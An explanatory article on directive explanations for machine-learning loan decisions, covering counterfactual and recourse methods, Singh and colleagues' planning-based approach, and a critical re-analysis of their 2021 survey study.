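# Directive Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions: The Work of Ronal Singh and Colleagues

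## Counterfactual explanations before 2021 and what they left out

In a test scenario that researchers built from a real lending record, a character named Evan earns $30,000 a year and asks a lender for $12,500 over 60 months. A credit-scoring algorithm rejects him because of his income, but would have approved the loan if he had earned more than $42,000. Evan faces the ordinary problem of working out what he could do to get a different decision next time.

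Evan needs what computer scientists call *recourse*, a person's ability to change an unfavourable algorithmic decision by changing something about their situation. The usual proposal for helping people like him is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The input values that would change the decision are the *counterfactual state*, which for Evan is an income above $42,000. A *directive explanation* includes the same information and adds what the person could do to reach that state.

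Ronal Singh, Paul Dourish, Tim Miller and four co-authors, nearly all at the University of Melbourne, proposed directive explanations in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, a preprint posted in February 2021 that reports one online study about loans. A 2023 journal article with the same title, in ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems, reports two other studies, so a finding from one version may not appear in the other.

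The preprint compares three forms of explanation. Evan's versions all contain the $42,000 threshold and differ in what comes with it:

- The *non-directive* explanation, the studies' name for a counterfactual explanation that recommends no action, stops at the threshold. With an income above $42,000, Evan could have had the loan.
- The *directive-specific* explanation adds concrete action. Evan could raise his income by "getting a promotion, a secondary job, or finding a new job".
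- The *directive-generic* explanation adds only a class of actions: "You should find approaches to increase your income."

Another applicant, Julie, illustrates the contrast more clearly than Evan, because a directive-specific explanation is supposed to contain one action and his contains three. Julie's debts are 52% of her income and need to fall to 33%. Her specific directive is to pay off her car loan, and her generic one is to reduce her total debt. But Evan's case is more instructive, partly because many participants found his directives condescending, and partly because "earn more" is a poor description of anything a person can do.

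### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the standard method for finding a counterfactual state in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and they wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without requiring lenders to explain the inside of a complicated model.

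Their method turns ordinary training around. Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the input instead, looking for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this expression, x is the applicant's actual record, x′ is a hypothetical record, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is the squared gap between f(x′) and y′. The second term measures how far x′ is from x, which keeps the search from choosing an approved record very different from Evan's. If the second term were the only one, the best answer would be Evan's own record, unchanged. λ sets the weight on getting the wanted output. In practice, the search solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

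Much depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k: the typical distance, in the data, between a person's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change small if people commonly differ by that much. Summing absolute changes, rather than squared ones, tends to produce answers that alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier to communicate.

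One of their examples shows how the choice of distance affects the result. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search with plain squared distance proposed a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside the real range. With the weighted distance, it left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

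In the same experiment, the final counterfactuals for two Black students combined a higher exam score with being white. Wachter and colleagues rightly present this as valuable evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, but it is useless as guidance for the students. The method's main weakness as a source of advice is that its objective does not account for which features a person can change.

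### The cheapest change within reach

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put that restriction into the problem. They look for a change a to the applicant's record x:

minimise cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = +1  and  a ∈ A(x)

The first condition requires the changed record to get the desired decision, +1. The second requires the change to come from A(x), the set of changes open to someone with record x. This set excludes changes to age and other immutable features. It allows a person to gain a doctorate but not lose one, and it rules out going from five credit cards to half a card. Among the changes that meet both conditions, the method picks the one with the lowest cost. One of their cost functions uses population percentiles and assigns a higher cost to a shift when the person already ranks higher, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile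 of income has a higher cost than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

The method covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. This restriction guarantees that a solver will either find the easiest permitted change or prove that none exists, in which case the model gives the person no recourse. A search like Wachter's cannot prove this, because an actionable change may exist even if the search fails to find one. In a test on credit-card data, Ustun and colleagues traced missing recourse to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggested replacing it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change over time.

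Both methods can produce several answers for the same person. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from different random points and keep the distinct solutions. Ustun and colleagues solve their problem repeatedly, each time excluding the combination of features just used, and call the resulting list a flipset. In their hypothetical example, a rejected applicant could get approved in any of three ways: by cutting five credit cards to three, reducing debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

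Applicants are given several counterfactuals because the lender does not know which changes each of them can make. One person may be able to raise their income this year while another with the same record cannot, so a single set of permitted changes A(x) for everyone with that record will be wrong for some of them. A varied list is meant to include at least one change that suits the applicant, but it may not, and the applicant still has to work out what each change would involve.

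### A destination without a route

Ustun's formulation calls the change *a* an "action", which is misleading because *a* is not something a person can perform. For Evan, *a* would be an entry of +$12,000 in the income column. He can ask for a raise, look for another employer or take evening shifts, and each of these may or may not increase his income. Singh and colleagues describe the omission in terms from automated planning, the field they later draw on for their method of generating directives. In those terms, a counterfactual supplies the initial state and the goal state but leaves out the actions between them.

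In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticise the assumption that it is obvious which actions will change a feature. They acknowledge that it works when the feature itself suggests the action. For example, someone who needs to reduce their total lines of credit can cancel a card or repay a loan. But they point out that even this step feels automatic only because the reader already knows how credit works and supplies the causal link without noticing.

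Income is harder, as their example of a model with two features, income and length of employment, shows. Someone who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and can still be rejected. Staying and waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the counterfactual specified can be enough for approval. The time needed also matters, because if six more months in the job would be enough, six months of gruelling work to get a raise would be wasted.

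This bears directly on Evan. His profile gives five years of employment, and everything in the profile went into the model. Singh and colleagues found his $42,000 threshold by varying his income while holding his other features still, yet one of his three directives is to find a new job, which would not hold them still. Whether the move would cost him the loan depends on the weight the model gives to employment length. Evan has no way of knowing, since his explanation mentions only income. (Ustun and colleagues concede the same problem for flipsets: a person can follow one faithfully and fail, having unknowingly changed a feature it did not list.)

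Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They take an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and a lender that approves when

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000, so they are $25,000 short. Changing one feature at a time, they need either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. The second is the nearest counterfactual. Now suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. The calculation then has three steps:

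1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from elsewhere.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 plus $2,500, or $28,000, and the total reaches exactly $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual. By Karimi's measure of effort, which divides each change by the feature's range, adding $5,000 directly to the balance takes about twice as much effort as this raise. The raise takes less effort even though it leaves the applicant with a record further from the original than the nearest counterfactual is, so distance between records is a poor guide to effort.

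Side effects can also prevent a suggested change from working. In another of Karimi's examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to reach the higher altitude given in a counterfactual. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues can therefore specify when it is safe to read actions off a counterfactual. Changing exactly the features that differ is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual only if no other feature depends on them. This condition always holds when all of a model's features are independent, but few real credit models are like that. The person could instead hold every dependent feature in place, but that may be difficult or impossible, and the effort calculated for the counterfactual does not include it.

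Their alternative is to search over interventions and compute the knock-on effects of each before checking the decision. In a German credit dataset, a 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938. The older approach's suggestion amounted to waiting six years, while theirs was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which took 42% less effort by the researchers' formula. Across 50 rejected people, the older approach's suggestions took on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. The new search could not have done worse, because it can choose any workable action the old one could. The size of the difference depends on a causal diagram the researchers drew themselves and on an effort formula that no applicant had any say in.

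That dependence is the best argument for the simpler method. Wachter and colleagues treated features as independent and called this assumption naive. They defended it because accurate causal models are difficult to build and harder to explain to lay people, and because a counterfactual can also help someone spot an error in their data without a causal model. Both points seem right, but neither helps Evan raise his income.

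Karimi's method also doesn't quite tell a loan applicant what to do. Its output is still a change to a variable, such as a salary $10,000 higher. Karimi and colleagues leave acts that change several variables at once to later work, and give finding a better-paid job as an example. In 2021, explanations still didn't name the act itself. Barocas and colleagues had already pointed out that to recommend steps that fit a person's life, a lender must either guess at that life or collect a great deal of information about it.

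### What rejected applicants receive

Lenders give people less information than any of these methods would. United States law requires them to send rejected applicants a notice with the principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. One of the regulator's sample reasons is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Evan would not learn about the $42,000 from a notice like that, let alone about second jobs.

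Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that lenders typically choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A feature can score highly even if the applicant cannot change it, or if changing it would not alter the decision. To see how often this happens, Cheon and colleagues simulated the practice on three public lending datasets, listing the four top-scoring features for each rejected person.

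On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with a logistic regression model, 22.2% of rejected applicants had no recourse, and another 36.8% needed to change two or more features together. The remaining 41.0% could succeed by changing one feature, and a perfect list would have given each of them a feature that works on its own. SHAP's lists did so for 22.7% of rejected applicants, and LIME's for 7.3%. The share with no recourse ranged from 0.2% to 53.1% across datasets and models. These estimates are favourable because the simulation ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone, such as getting younger, and treated a raise like Evan's as available to anyone who needed it.

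## The planning model for generating directives, 2021 to 2023

To supply the missing act, Singh and colleagues treat recourse as a planning problem. Their preprint defines a directive explanation as a tuple:

de = (x, c, π, f, y, y′)

Julie's case gives each element a value:

- x is the record the lender scored. Julie earns $55,000, has a credit rating of E and a debt-to-income ratio of 52%, and wants $18,000 over 60 months. She has a car loan and a mortgage.
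- c is the counterfactual state, here the same record with a ratio of 33%.
- π is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. It is the source of the directives that take her from x to c.
- f is the machine learning model.
- y = f(x) is the current decision, a denial.
- y′ = f(c) is the decision she wants, an approval.

Any existing counterfactual generator can supply c, so the new work is all in π.

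A policy assigns an action to every state Julie might end up in. The directive she reads, "Pay off your car loan", is the first of these actions. If she pays off the loan and her ratio falls only to 40%, the policy already contains a next action.

### Four requirements and a Markov decision process

Singh and colleagues set four requirements for a model that generates π. The actions must lead to c, or at least make c more likely. The model must allow for several routes to the same c, and for uncertainty about what an action will achieve. It must also include the costs of actions, which can differ between people.

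An ordinary list of steps could meet the first two requirements. Uncertainty is what makes a list inadequate, because a request for promotion may fail and the person then needs something else to try. A *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice, has a place for all four. It consists of (S, A, P, R, λ):

- S is the set of states, here the possible records of an applicant.
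- A is the set of actions.
- P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition.
- λ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It has nothing to do with the λ in Wachter's method.

The applicant's record x becomes the initial state, c becomes the goal, and a solver looks for the policy π with the highest expected total discounted reward. In the preprint's simplest version, the applicant receives a reward only on reaching the goal. That version leaves out the fourth requirement, and to include it the modeller has to enter costs as negative rewards in R.

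The choice of goal matters more than the preprint suggests. Suppose Evan moves to a job that pays $43,000. His length of employment resets, so his new record is not c, even if the lender would approve it. A planner that rewards only reaching c counts the move as a failure. A planner that rewards any approved record would run Evan's whole new record through f and get the right answer whether or not the lender would approve it. The second design seems clearly better, but the later implementation used a single c as its goal.

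### Julie's $871

The preprint does not define Julie's ratio. If it means monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income, the sum is simple:

- Her monthly income is $55,000 / 12, or $4,583.33.
- At 52%, her debt payments are $2,383.33 a month.
- At 33%, they would be $1,512.50.

She must therefore cut her payments by about $871 a month. According to her directive, paying off the car loan will bring the ratio below 33%. This is true only if the car payment is at least $871, and her profile doesn't include the amount. If the payment were $500, the plan would need a second step to cut another $371, perhaps refinancing the mortgage. She could instead leave her debts alone, but she would then need a salary of about $86,700.

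Julie, who is trying to borrow $18,000, may also not have the money to pay off her existing loan. With three years of $871 payments left, she would still have to pay more than $31,000, less any interest she saved by paying early.

An MDP handles this by weighing the chance of success against the cost. Take two plans with invented numbers, where approval is worth 10 to the applicant and she bears the cost whether or not the plan works:

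- Plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and costs 3, so it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3.
- Plan B succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 5, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4.

Plan B is better. But if B costs this person 7, its value falls to 2, and she should get plan A instead. Two applicants with identical records and the same threshold can therefore need different directives. If approval is worth only 4 to her, both plans have a negative value at the original costs and she does best to do nothing, which is advice a counterfactual explanation cannot provide.

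### From Q-learning to tree search

For the 2021 study, Singh and colleagues built a proof of concept with *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a): how much reward will follow if the person takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. It tries actions in a simulation and corrects the table after each one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + λ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

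Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum term passes value from later steps to earlier ones. Once the program has found that refinancing the mortgage leads to approval, the estimate for the earlier step of paying off the car loan rises too. After enough trials, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

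The program generated directives for only some of the fifteen loan scenarios. The researchers used its output as examples and then wrote all the explanations by hand, so the preprint's study provides evidence about directives written by people but little about Q-learning.

Participants in a later experiment saw machine-generated directives. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) produced directives for loan applicants and for employees who a model predicted would resign, and credited the method to the 2023 article. They first used an algorithm by Chris Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, to find the closest record with the other outcome. That record became the goal state for a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which they call "generic" and whose parameters they give in an appendix. They then used a template to turn the results into text and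 tables.

Programs for chess and Go commonly use this kind of search, as *McXai* (2022) explains in applying it to explanations. In a game, the nodes of the tree are positions and the edges are moves. For Julie, the nodes are records and the edges are actions, with her current record at the root. The search repeats four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, it moves to the child node with the highest score, and continues until it reaches a node with no children.
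2. *Expansion.* It adds one or more children to that node, each the result of an available action.
3. *Simulation.* From a new child, it takes random actions until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps, and notes the reward.
4. *Backpropagation.* It adds the reward, and one visit, to every node on the path back to the root.

The usual score, which Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, also uses, is

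UCT(n) = W(n) / N(n) + k · √(log N(parent) / N(n))

where W(n) is the total reward recorded at node n, N(n) is its number of visits, and k is a constant, √2 in Tabei's experiments. The first term is the average reward so far. The second is larger for nodes that the search has rarely visited.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search has visited Julie's root ten times. It has tried paying off the car loan seven times, with an average reward of 0.7, and taking a second job three times, with an average of 0.5. The scores are about 1.51 and 1.74, so the search tries the second job next, despite its lower average, because three trials are weak evidence. As the visits accumulate, the scores depend mostly on the averages.

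When the search stops, the most-visited action at the root is the first directive, the most-visited action at the next node is the second, and so on. If an action can have several outcomes, the tree needs a branch for each, and the result is a plan with contingencies.

Tree search suits recourse better than Q-learning in one way, because it plans from a single applicant's record, while a Q-learning table also stores estimates for records that the applicant may never have. Both methods depend on a simulation, however, and a good score in the simulation does not show that the simulation resembles Julie's life.

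### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to supply the model's actions, transition probabilities and costs. Singh and colleagues took the actions from six financial-advice websites, including those of Experian and Credit Karma, choosing steps that experts commonly recommend. These websites are a sensible source of actions, but they don't provide the transition probabilities or costs.

Another applicant in the preprint, Judith, has a credit rating of F and needs a C. Her directive is to set up automatic deductions from her savings account so that she pays her credit card on time, which "could" give her a C in six months. An advice page can supply this kind of action. The preprint gives no data on how often it takes someone from F to C in six months, which is part of P, and reports no transition probabilities or costs for any other action.

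Small errors in these numbers can change the advice. In the earlier example, plan B stops being the better plan once its chance of success falls below 0.8. A lender that knows Evan's salary and his five years of employment is unlikely to be able to estimate his chance of a promotion that precisely.

Applicants at least know about their own costs. Singh and colleagues suggest learning these costs through dialogue, and accept that people would have to disclose personal information. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, goes further and rejects a single cost function for everyone. He instead proposes an interactive tool, the Feature Space Navigator, in which people change the features and judge which changes are plausible for them. This avoids guessing anyone's costs, but applicants must again find an action themselves.

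### Compared with a causal model

The MDP can represent the actions that Karimi and colleagues left to later work, such as changing jobs, and the possibility that an action fails. Its actions have names a person would recognise, so the solver's output is close to a directive.

But the MDP still requires causal knowledge. P(s, new job, s′) is a causal claim about what happens to someone who changes jobs. If the modeller forgets that savings tend to rise with salary, the planner will miss easier routes, much as the nearest counterfactual did in Karimi's example. The MDP arguably requires more knowledge than a causal model, because a causal model uses one set of equations for any intervention, while an MDP needs probabilities for each action in each state. The MDP could specify what an action changes directly, and a causal model could compute the effects that follow.

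Neither approach can guarantee much without that knowledge. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, Karimi's group proved that no one can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A later probabilistic method achieves recourse with high probability using only the causal graph, which shows which features affect which but doesn't include the equations. High probability seems a more realistic standard for directives too, since Singh's first requirement is only that an action make c more likely.

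Causal recourse and the MDP model both handle time poorly. Beretta criticises causal recourse for ignoring how long changes take to have an effect, adds time to the cost of a recommendation, and argues that leaving it out can worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. An MDP has steps and a discount factor, but closing a credit card and waiting six months for a better rating each count as one step unless the modeller divides them into smaller steps.

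### Other ways to generate sequences

Other researchers were also moving from end states to sequences of actions. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021), posted two months after the preprint, looks for an ordered series of actions and treats the states along the way as part of the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds a path from the original record to the counterfactual in pieces, so it can represent when and in what order to act, and which actions a person cannot carry out at the same time. The paper demonstrates this on the discharge of intensive-care patients.

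*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) redefines the "nearest" counterfactual. It starts from the actions that led to the outcome and defines the explanation as the closest executable sequence of actions that would have led to a different outcome. Closeness can depend on the length of the sequences or the cost of their actions. This suits recourse better than distance between records does, because a person has to carry out the plan.

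Tabei applies Monte Carlo tree search to recourse, with a language model in the expansion phase. At each node, the language model proposes several edits to the applicant's record. A program discards those that break the constraints, and the decision model checks the rest. On four datasets, with 30 calls to the language model, the method returned more distinct counterfactuals than the three older methods in the main comparison, although one of these, DiCE, changed fewer features and searched faster. Singh uses the same algorithm for a different task. The edges in Tabei's search tree are edits such as a higher income, so the search finds more counterfactuals but not the actions that would lead an applicant to them.

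The most direct response to the problem of missing numbers comes from Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*. They learn costs from the histories of past users, on the assumption that what people in a similar position usually do next is cheap:

cost(x | x_prev) ∝ −log p(x | x_prev)

Here x_prev is the person's current record and p is the probability, estimated from those histories, that x comes next. If 20% of similar people move to one state and 5% to another, the cost of the second move is about 1.9 times that of the first. Madaan and Bedathur predict the next record with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into data in stages. They steer each stage towards records that the decision model approves. They also extend the method to recourse that takes several steps, and report lower costs and more successful recourse than the methods they compared it with.

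This removes the hand-written cost function, but how often people take an action does not show how hard it is for a particular person. Few people in Evan's position may take a second job because few are offered one, or because most have children to look after. If Evan has an offer and no children, their behaviour makes the job look harder for him than it is. The experiments cannot show how much this matters, because two of the three datasets are synthetic and the third adds invented dynamics to real census records. For the synthetic loan data, the researchers wrote the rules for how people's lives change over 30 years, so they still had to supply knowledge by hand, in the simulated histories instead of the cost function.

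The method's output is also a future record, which only sometimes identifies an action the person can take. In one sample history, a woman moves from technical support into management at 25 and completes a vocational degree at 27, when her income passes $50,000. A change in the education column is close to an instruction, but if Evan were shown a change in his income column, he would still not know how to achieve it.

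## The 2021 loan study and the reasons participants gave

In the 2021 preprint, Singh and colleagues used a survey about fifteen loan applications to test whether people want a lender to tell them what to do. They trained a logistic regression model on records from the online lender Lending Club, and it predicted defaults with 85% accuracy. They picked fifteen customers at random, of whom the model had rejected nine, including Evan and Julie, and approved six.

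Each participant acted as the loan officer rather than the applicant. They had to pass on the decision with an explanation, and ranked the three forms of explanation from most to least suitable. Because a directive is longer than a bare threshold, the researchers padded the non-directive version until all three were about the same length, to keep length from influencing the rankings. They also randomized the order of the scenarios and of the explanations within each. After every ranking, participants could write down their reasons and what else they would have liked to know about the customer.

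Seventy workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk took part for $9 an hour. The researchers excluded 16 whose written reasons suggested they were not engaged, such as those who gave one-word answers or repeated the same answer for every scenario. The remaining 54 spent an average of 31 minutes on the survey, or about two minutes for each of its 15 scenarios, and produced 810 rankings.

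### What people chose

| | Directive-specific | Directive-generic | Non-directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first, out of 810 | 396 (49%) | 214 (26%) | 200 (25%) |
| Ranked last, out of 810 | 176 (22%) | 212 (26%) | 422 (52%) |
| Mean first choices per person, out of 15 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 3.70 |

Only the specific directive had a clear advantage in first choices. It received 49%, where random choice would give 33%, and was the most popular option in twelve of the fifteen scenarios. The generic directive did worse than chance and barely better than the non-directive explanation. The two directive forms together received 75% of first choices, but random choice would have given them 67% because they were two of the three options.

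The full rankings are kinder to the generic form. To simulate a choice between only two explanations, Singh and colleagues deleted the generic option from every ranking, and the specific form then beat the non-directive one in 558 of 810 cases (69%). Their totals also settle a comparison they did not report:

1. Deleting the generic option moved 162 first choices to the specific form, so 162 rankings ran generic, specific, non-directive.
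2. The non-directive form came last in 422 rankings, so the other 260 of these ran specific, generic, non-directive.
3. Adding those 260 to the 214 rankings with the generic form first gives 474 in which it beat the non-directive form, or 59%.

People therefore seem to have mildly preferred a vague directive to none, though the researchers note that participants might have chosen differently if given only those two options.

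### Do the statistics hold up?

The preprint's first test, a chi-square test, compares the number of first choices each form received with the 270 expected on average if participants chose at random. Singh and colleagues report a value of 95.76, although their counts give 88.6. Either value would be very strong evidence against random choice if the 810 answers were independent, but each person gave fifteen of them. Someone who likes concrete advice will probably choose it repeatedly, and the test counts each repetition as independent evidence. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this mistake inflating the units of analysis, because the sample size should be the number of people, 54, rather than the number of answers.

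The researchers' second test, a Friedman test, deals with the problem by counting each person once. It ranks the three forms for each participant by how often that person put them first, then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. The result was χ² = 27.26 (p < 0.001), and recalculating it from the published counts for each participant gives the same value. In follow-up comparisons, participants preferred the specific form significantly more than each of the others.

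The test also gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between people's orderings that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orderings. Here it was 0.25, so the participants' orderings differed considerably. By a count from the same table, 36 of the 54 participants chose the specific form most often, eight the generic form and seven the non-directive form, and three had ties.

To explain the disagreement, Singh and colleagues used a regression that predicted each choice from the proportion of times the participant had chosen each form. They then added the corresponding proportions for each scenario, which raised McFadden's R², a measure of fit, from 0.14 to 0.22. They concluded that both the person and the scenario matter.

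But they computed these proportions from the same choices they were predicting. Each choice makes up a fifteenth of that person's proportion, so the regression would show some "individual preference" even if everyone had answered at random. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis and recommend using one part of the data to set up the analysis and another to test it.

The conclusion looks right, however. If every participant had the same 49% chance of choosing the specific form each time, the number of times they chose it would have a standard deviation of about √(15 × 0.49 × 0.51), or 1.9. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, with one person choosing it once and two people choosing it thirteen times. The number of participants who put the non-directive form first also varied by scenario, from 6 to 29.

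### Denied and approved loans

Much of the difference between scenarios depends on the lender's decision. The following figures are a recalculation from the preprint's counts for each scenario:

| First choices | Directive-specific | Directive-generic | Non-directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine denied loans (486 choices) | 265 (55%) | 123 (25%) | 98 (20%) |
| Six approved loans (324 choices) | 131 (40%) | 91 (28%) | 102 (31%) |

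Participants ranked one of the two directive forms first 80% of the time for denied loans and 69% of the time for approved loans, the latter close to the 67% expected by chance. Singh and colleagues noticed part of this pattern. The four scenarios in which the non-directive form did worst were all denials, and three of the four in which it did best were approvals. The researchers considered fifteen scenarios too few to draw a conclusion from.

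A more basic reason for caution is that a directive for an approved loan is strange. The applicant already has the outcome they wanted, so the counterfactual is a denial, and most of these "directives" described how to lose the loan. Amir, for example, got his loan because his credit card had a low spending limit. He is told that the lender would have refused him with a limit above $5,000, and then reads, "You could increase the spending limit on your credit card to get this amount." One participant apparently took this directive as helpful advice, and liked the "alternatives for Amir to get a higher spending limit".

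Some of the directives for approved loans make more sense as warnings. Ashley learns that missing her card payments for six months would lower her credit rating, and Kevin learns that using his card without paying it off could raise his credit utilisation too far. In these two scenarios, participants chose the specific form first 61 times out of 108, about the same share as for denied loans. Rachell's directive explains how she could have run up more credit inquiries. In her scenario and Amir's, participants chose the specific form first only 23 times out of 108. Participants may have liked directives for approved loans when the directives described a mistake worth avoiding. But the scenarios were grouped this way after the results were known, so this explanation is a guess that another study would need to test.

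Two scenarios also have flaws in their wording. The padding in Rachell's non-directive explanation added her current number of inquiries, which the directives leave out. Twenty-nine people ranked this explanation first, the most for a non-directive explanation in any scenario, but they may have wanted the extra fact rather than an explanation without advice. The flaw in Jim's scenario is more serious. The lender approved his loan with a debt-to-income ratio of 38%, but his generic explanation begins "For your loan application to be accepted", as if it had been rejected, and suggests that he see a financial adviser. Twenty people still ranked it first. Without Jim's scenario, the directives' share of first choices for approved loans falls to 66%.

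A small later experiment suggests that the wording is only part of the reason. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, asked 15 people to rate the usefulness of loan explanations from 1 to 5. Counterfactuals averaged 4.53 for rejected loans and 2.33 for approved ones. For approved loans, people gave a higher rating, 3.60, to statements about what applicants could change in their own favour and still be approved, such as "Even if you halve your down-payment, we will accept your application". (Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, have since extended such statements to include the feature that gives the applicant this leeway.) One of Singh's participants made a similar point, saying that with the loan approved, "the customer doesn't care what might have happened". Singh and colleagues reply that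 a business that borrows regularly might care, which is plausible, but none of their scenarios tested it.

### Why people wanted directives

The written reasons are harder to assess than the rankings. Singh and colleagues were still finalising their analysis of the reasons when they posted the preprint, and they quote examples without counting them, so readers can see which considerations came up but not how common they were.

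Many participants who chose directives said that directives gave the customer something to do. One described the non-directive version as "honest but will leave the customer wondering what to do next". Participants disagreed about how much detail the customer needed. Some liked the specific form because it left no doubt about the next step and, in Judith's case, because it included an estimate of how long the improvement would take. Others found the generic form more complete or more flexible. One preferred it for Evan because he could "get creative" about raising his income.

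The scenario of Paul, who asked for $20,000 over 60 months, complicates the idea that people were responding to the added action. His non-directive explanation already gave the terms the lender would have approved, $8,000 over 36 months. The specific directive added only that he could reapply on those terms. This is the easy case that Barocas and colleagues identified, in which the feature itself suggests the action, so the directive should add almost nothing. Yet 33 participants ranked the specific directive first, against 8 for the non-directive explanation. At least some of the preference must come from how a directive reads, perhaps because it sounds like an invitation to try again.

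Other participants valued knowing the decision boundary, the point at which the model would change its decision. Singh and colleagues present this mainly as a reason for choosing non-directive explanations of approved loans. They acknowledge that directives also contain the boundary, so wanting to know it cannot by itself explain why participants preferred explanations without advice. One supporting quotation also seems misplaced, because the participant liked learning how many defaults a woman had and how many she would need for approval, but the only scenario about defaults is Yolanda's, and her loan was denied. Hers is the other case in which only the non-directive version included the customer's current figure (more than five defaults), so this reason too may be about the extra detail.

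Participants also considered whether the customer could carry out the advice. One "picked based on how feasible I thought each strategy would be", and wanted to know how much spare income the customer had. Singh and colleagues infer that people were putting themselves in the customer's place and estimating how hard each action would be.

The profiles gave participants little information about what each person could afford. Two directives tied as the most popular in the study, with 38 first choices each. One told Julie to pay off her car loan, although nothing in her profile shows that she could afford it. The other told Asha, who was using 80% of her available credit, to pay off her credit card in full within three months. Her profile doesn't mention any savings either. Both steps are sensible in principle, and participants may have been judging them as general financial advice.

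### Evan and the better-paid job

Evan's scenario produced the most resistance to directives. First choices split almost evenly, with 20 for the specific form, 15 for the generic and 19 for the non-directive, but 26 of the 54 participants put the specific form last, compared with at most 16 in any other scenario. Many participants called the advice to seek a promotion or another job condescending or impolite. One wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done", and another thought the advice unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic.

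Singh and colleagues drew on financial-advice websites for their directives. They conclude that people may accept such advice when they read it on their own but resent it in an explanation. This seems right, because someone reading a website is looking for advice, whereas Evan asked for a loan and has just been refused.

From this, the researchers propose that some features are *semi-protected*. A person can change such a feature, unlike their age, but may not like a lender telling them to, or the lender may need to word the advice carefully. They compare this to guidance that doctors should avoid the word "obese" when discussing a patient's weight. They suggest that a non-directive explanation may be better for semi-protected features. Accordingly, Singh and colleagues' 2024 questionnaire for rating explanations includes an item on whether the information is "socially appropriate".

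The idea is useful, but it combines two complaints that need different remedies. The participant who found both of Evan's directives condescending also objected that they ignored his personal situation, since he might not be able to increase his income. Better phrasing could make the advice more polite, but it wouldn't help him earn more. The rankings suggest that tone was not the only problem. The generic version is the more commanding of the two ("You should" rather than "You could"), yet only 10 people ranked it last. It may have bothered them less because it was not based on assumptions about what Evan could do.

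A lender also probably could not draw up one list of semi-protected features for everyone. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a pilot in which 20 people chose between two ways of turning a loan rejection into an approval. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, though other people found it insulting to suggest that kind of change to Evan. Two participants both ranked the loan amount first among the features they might change, but one ranked credit score second and the other ranked it last. People also rejected options that required an implausibly large change to a feature. Some people would consider the 40% raise Evan needs unrealistic, however tactfully the lender suggested it.

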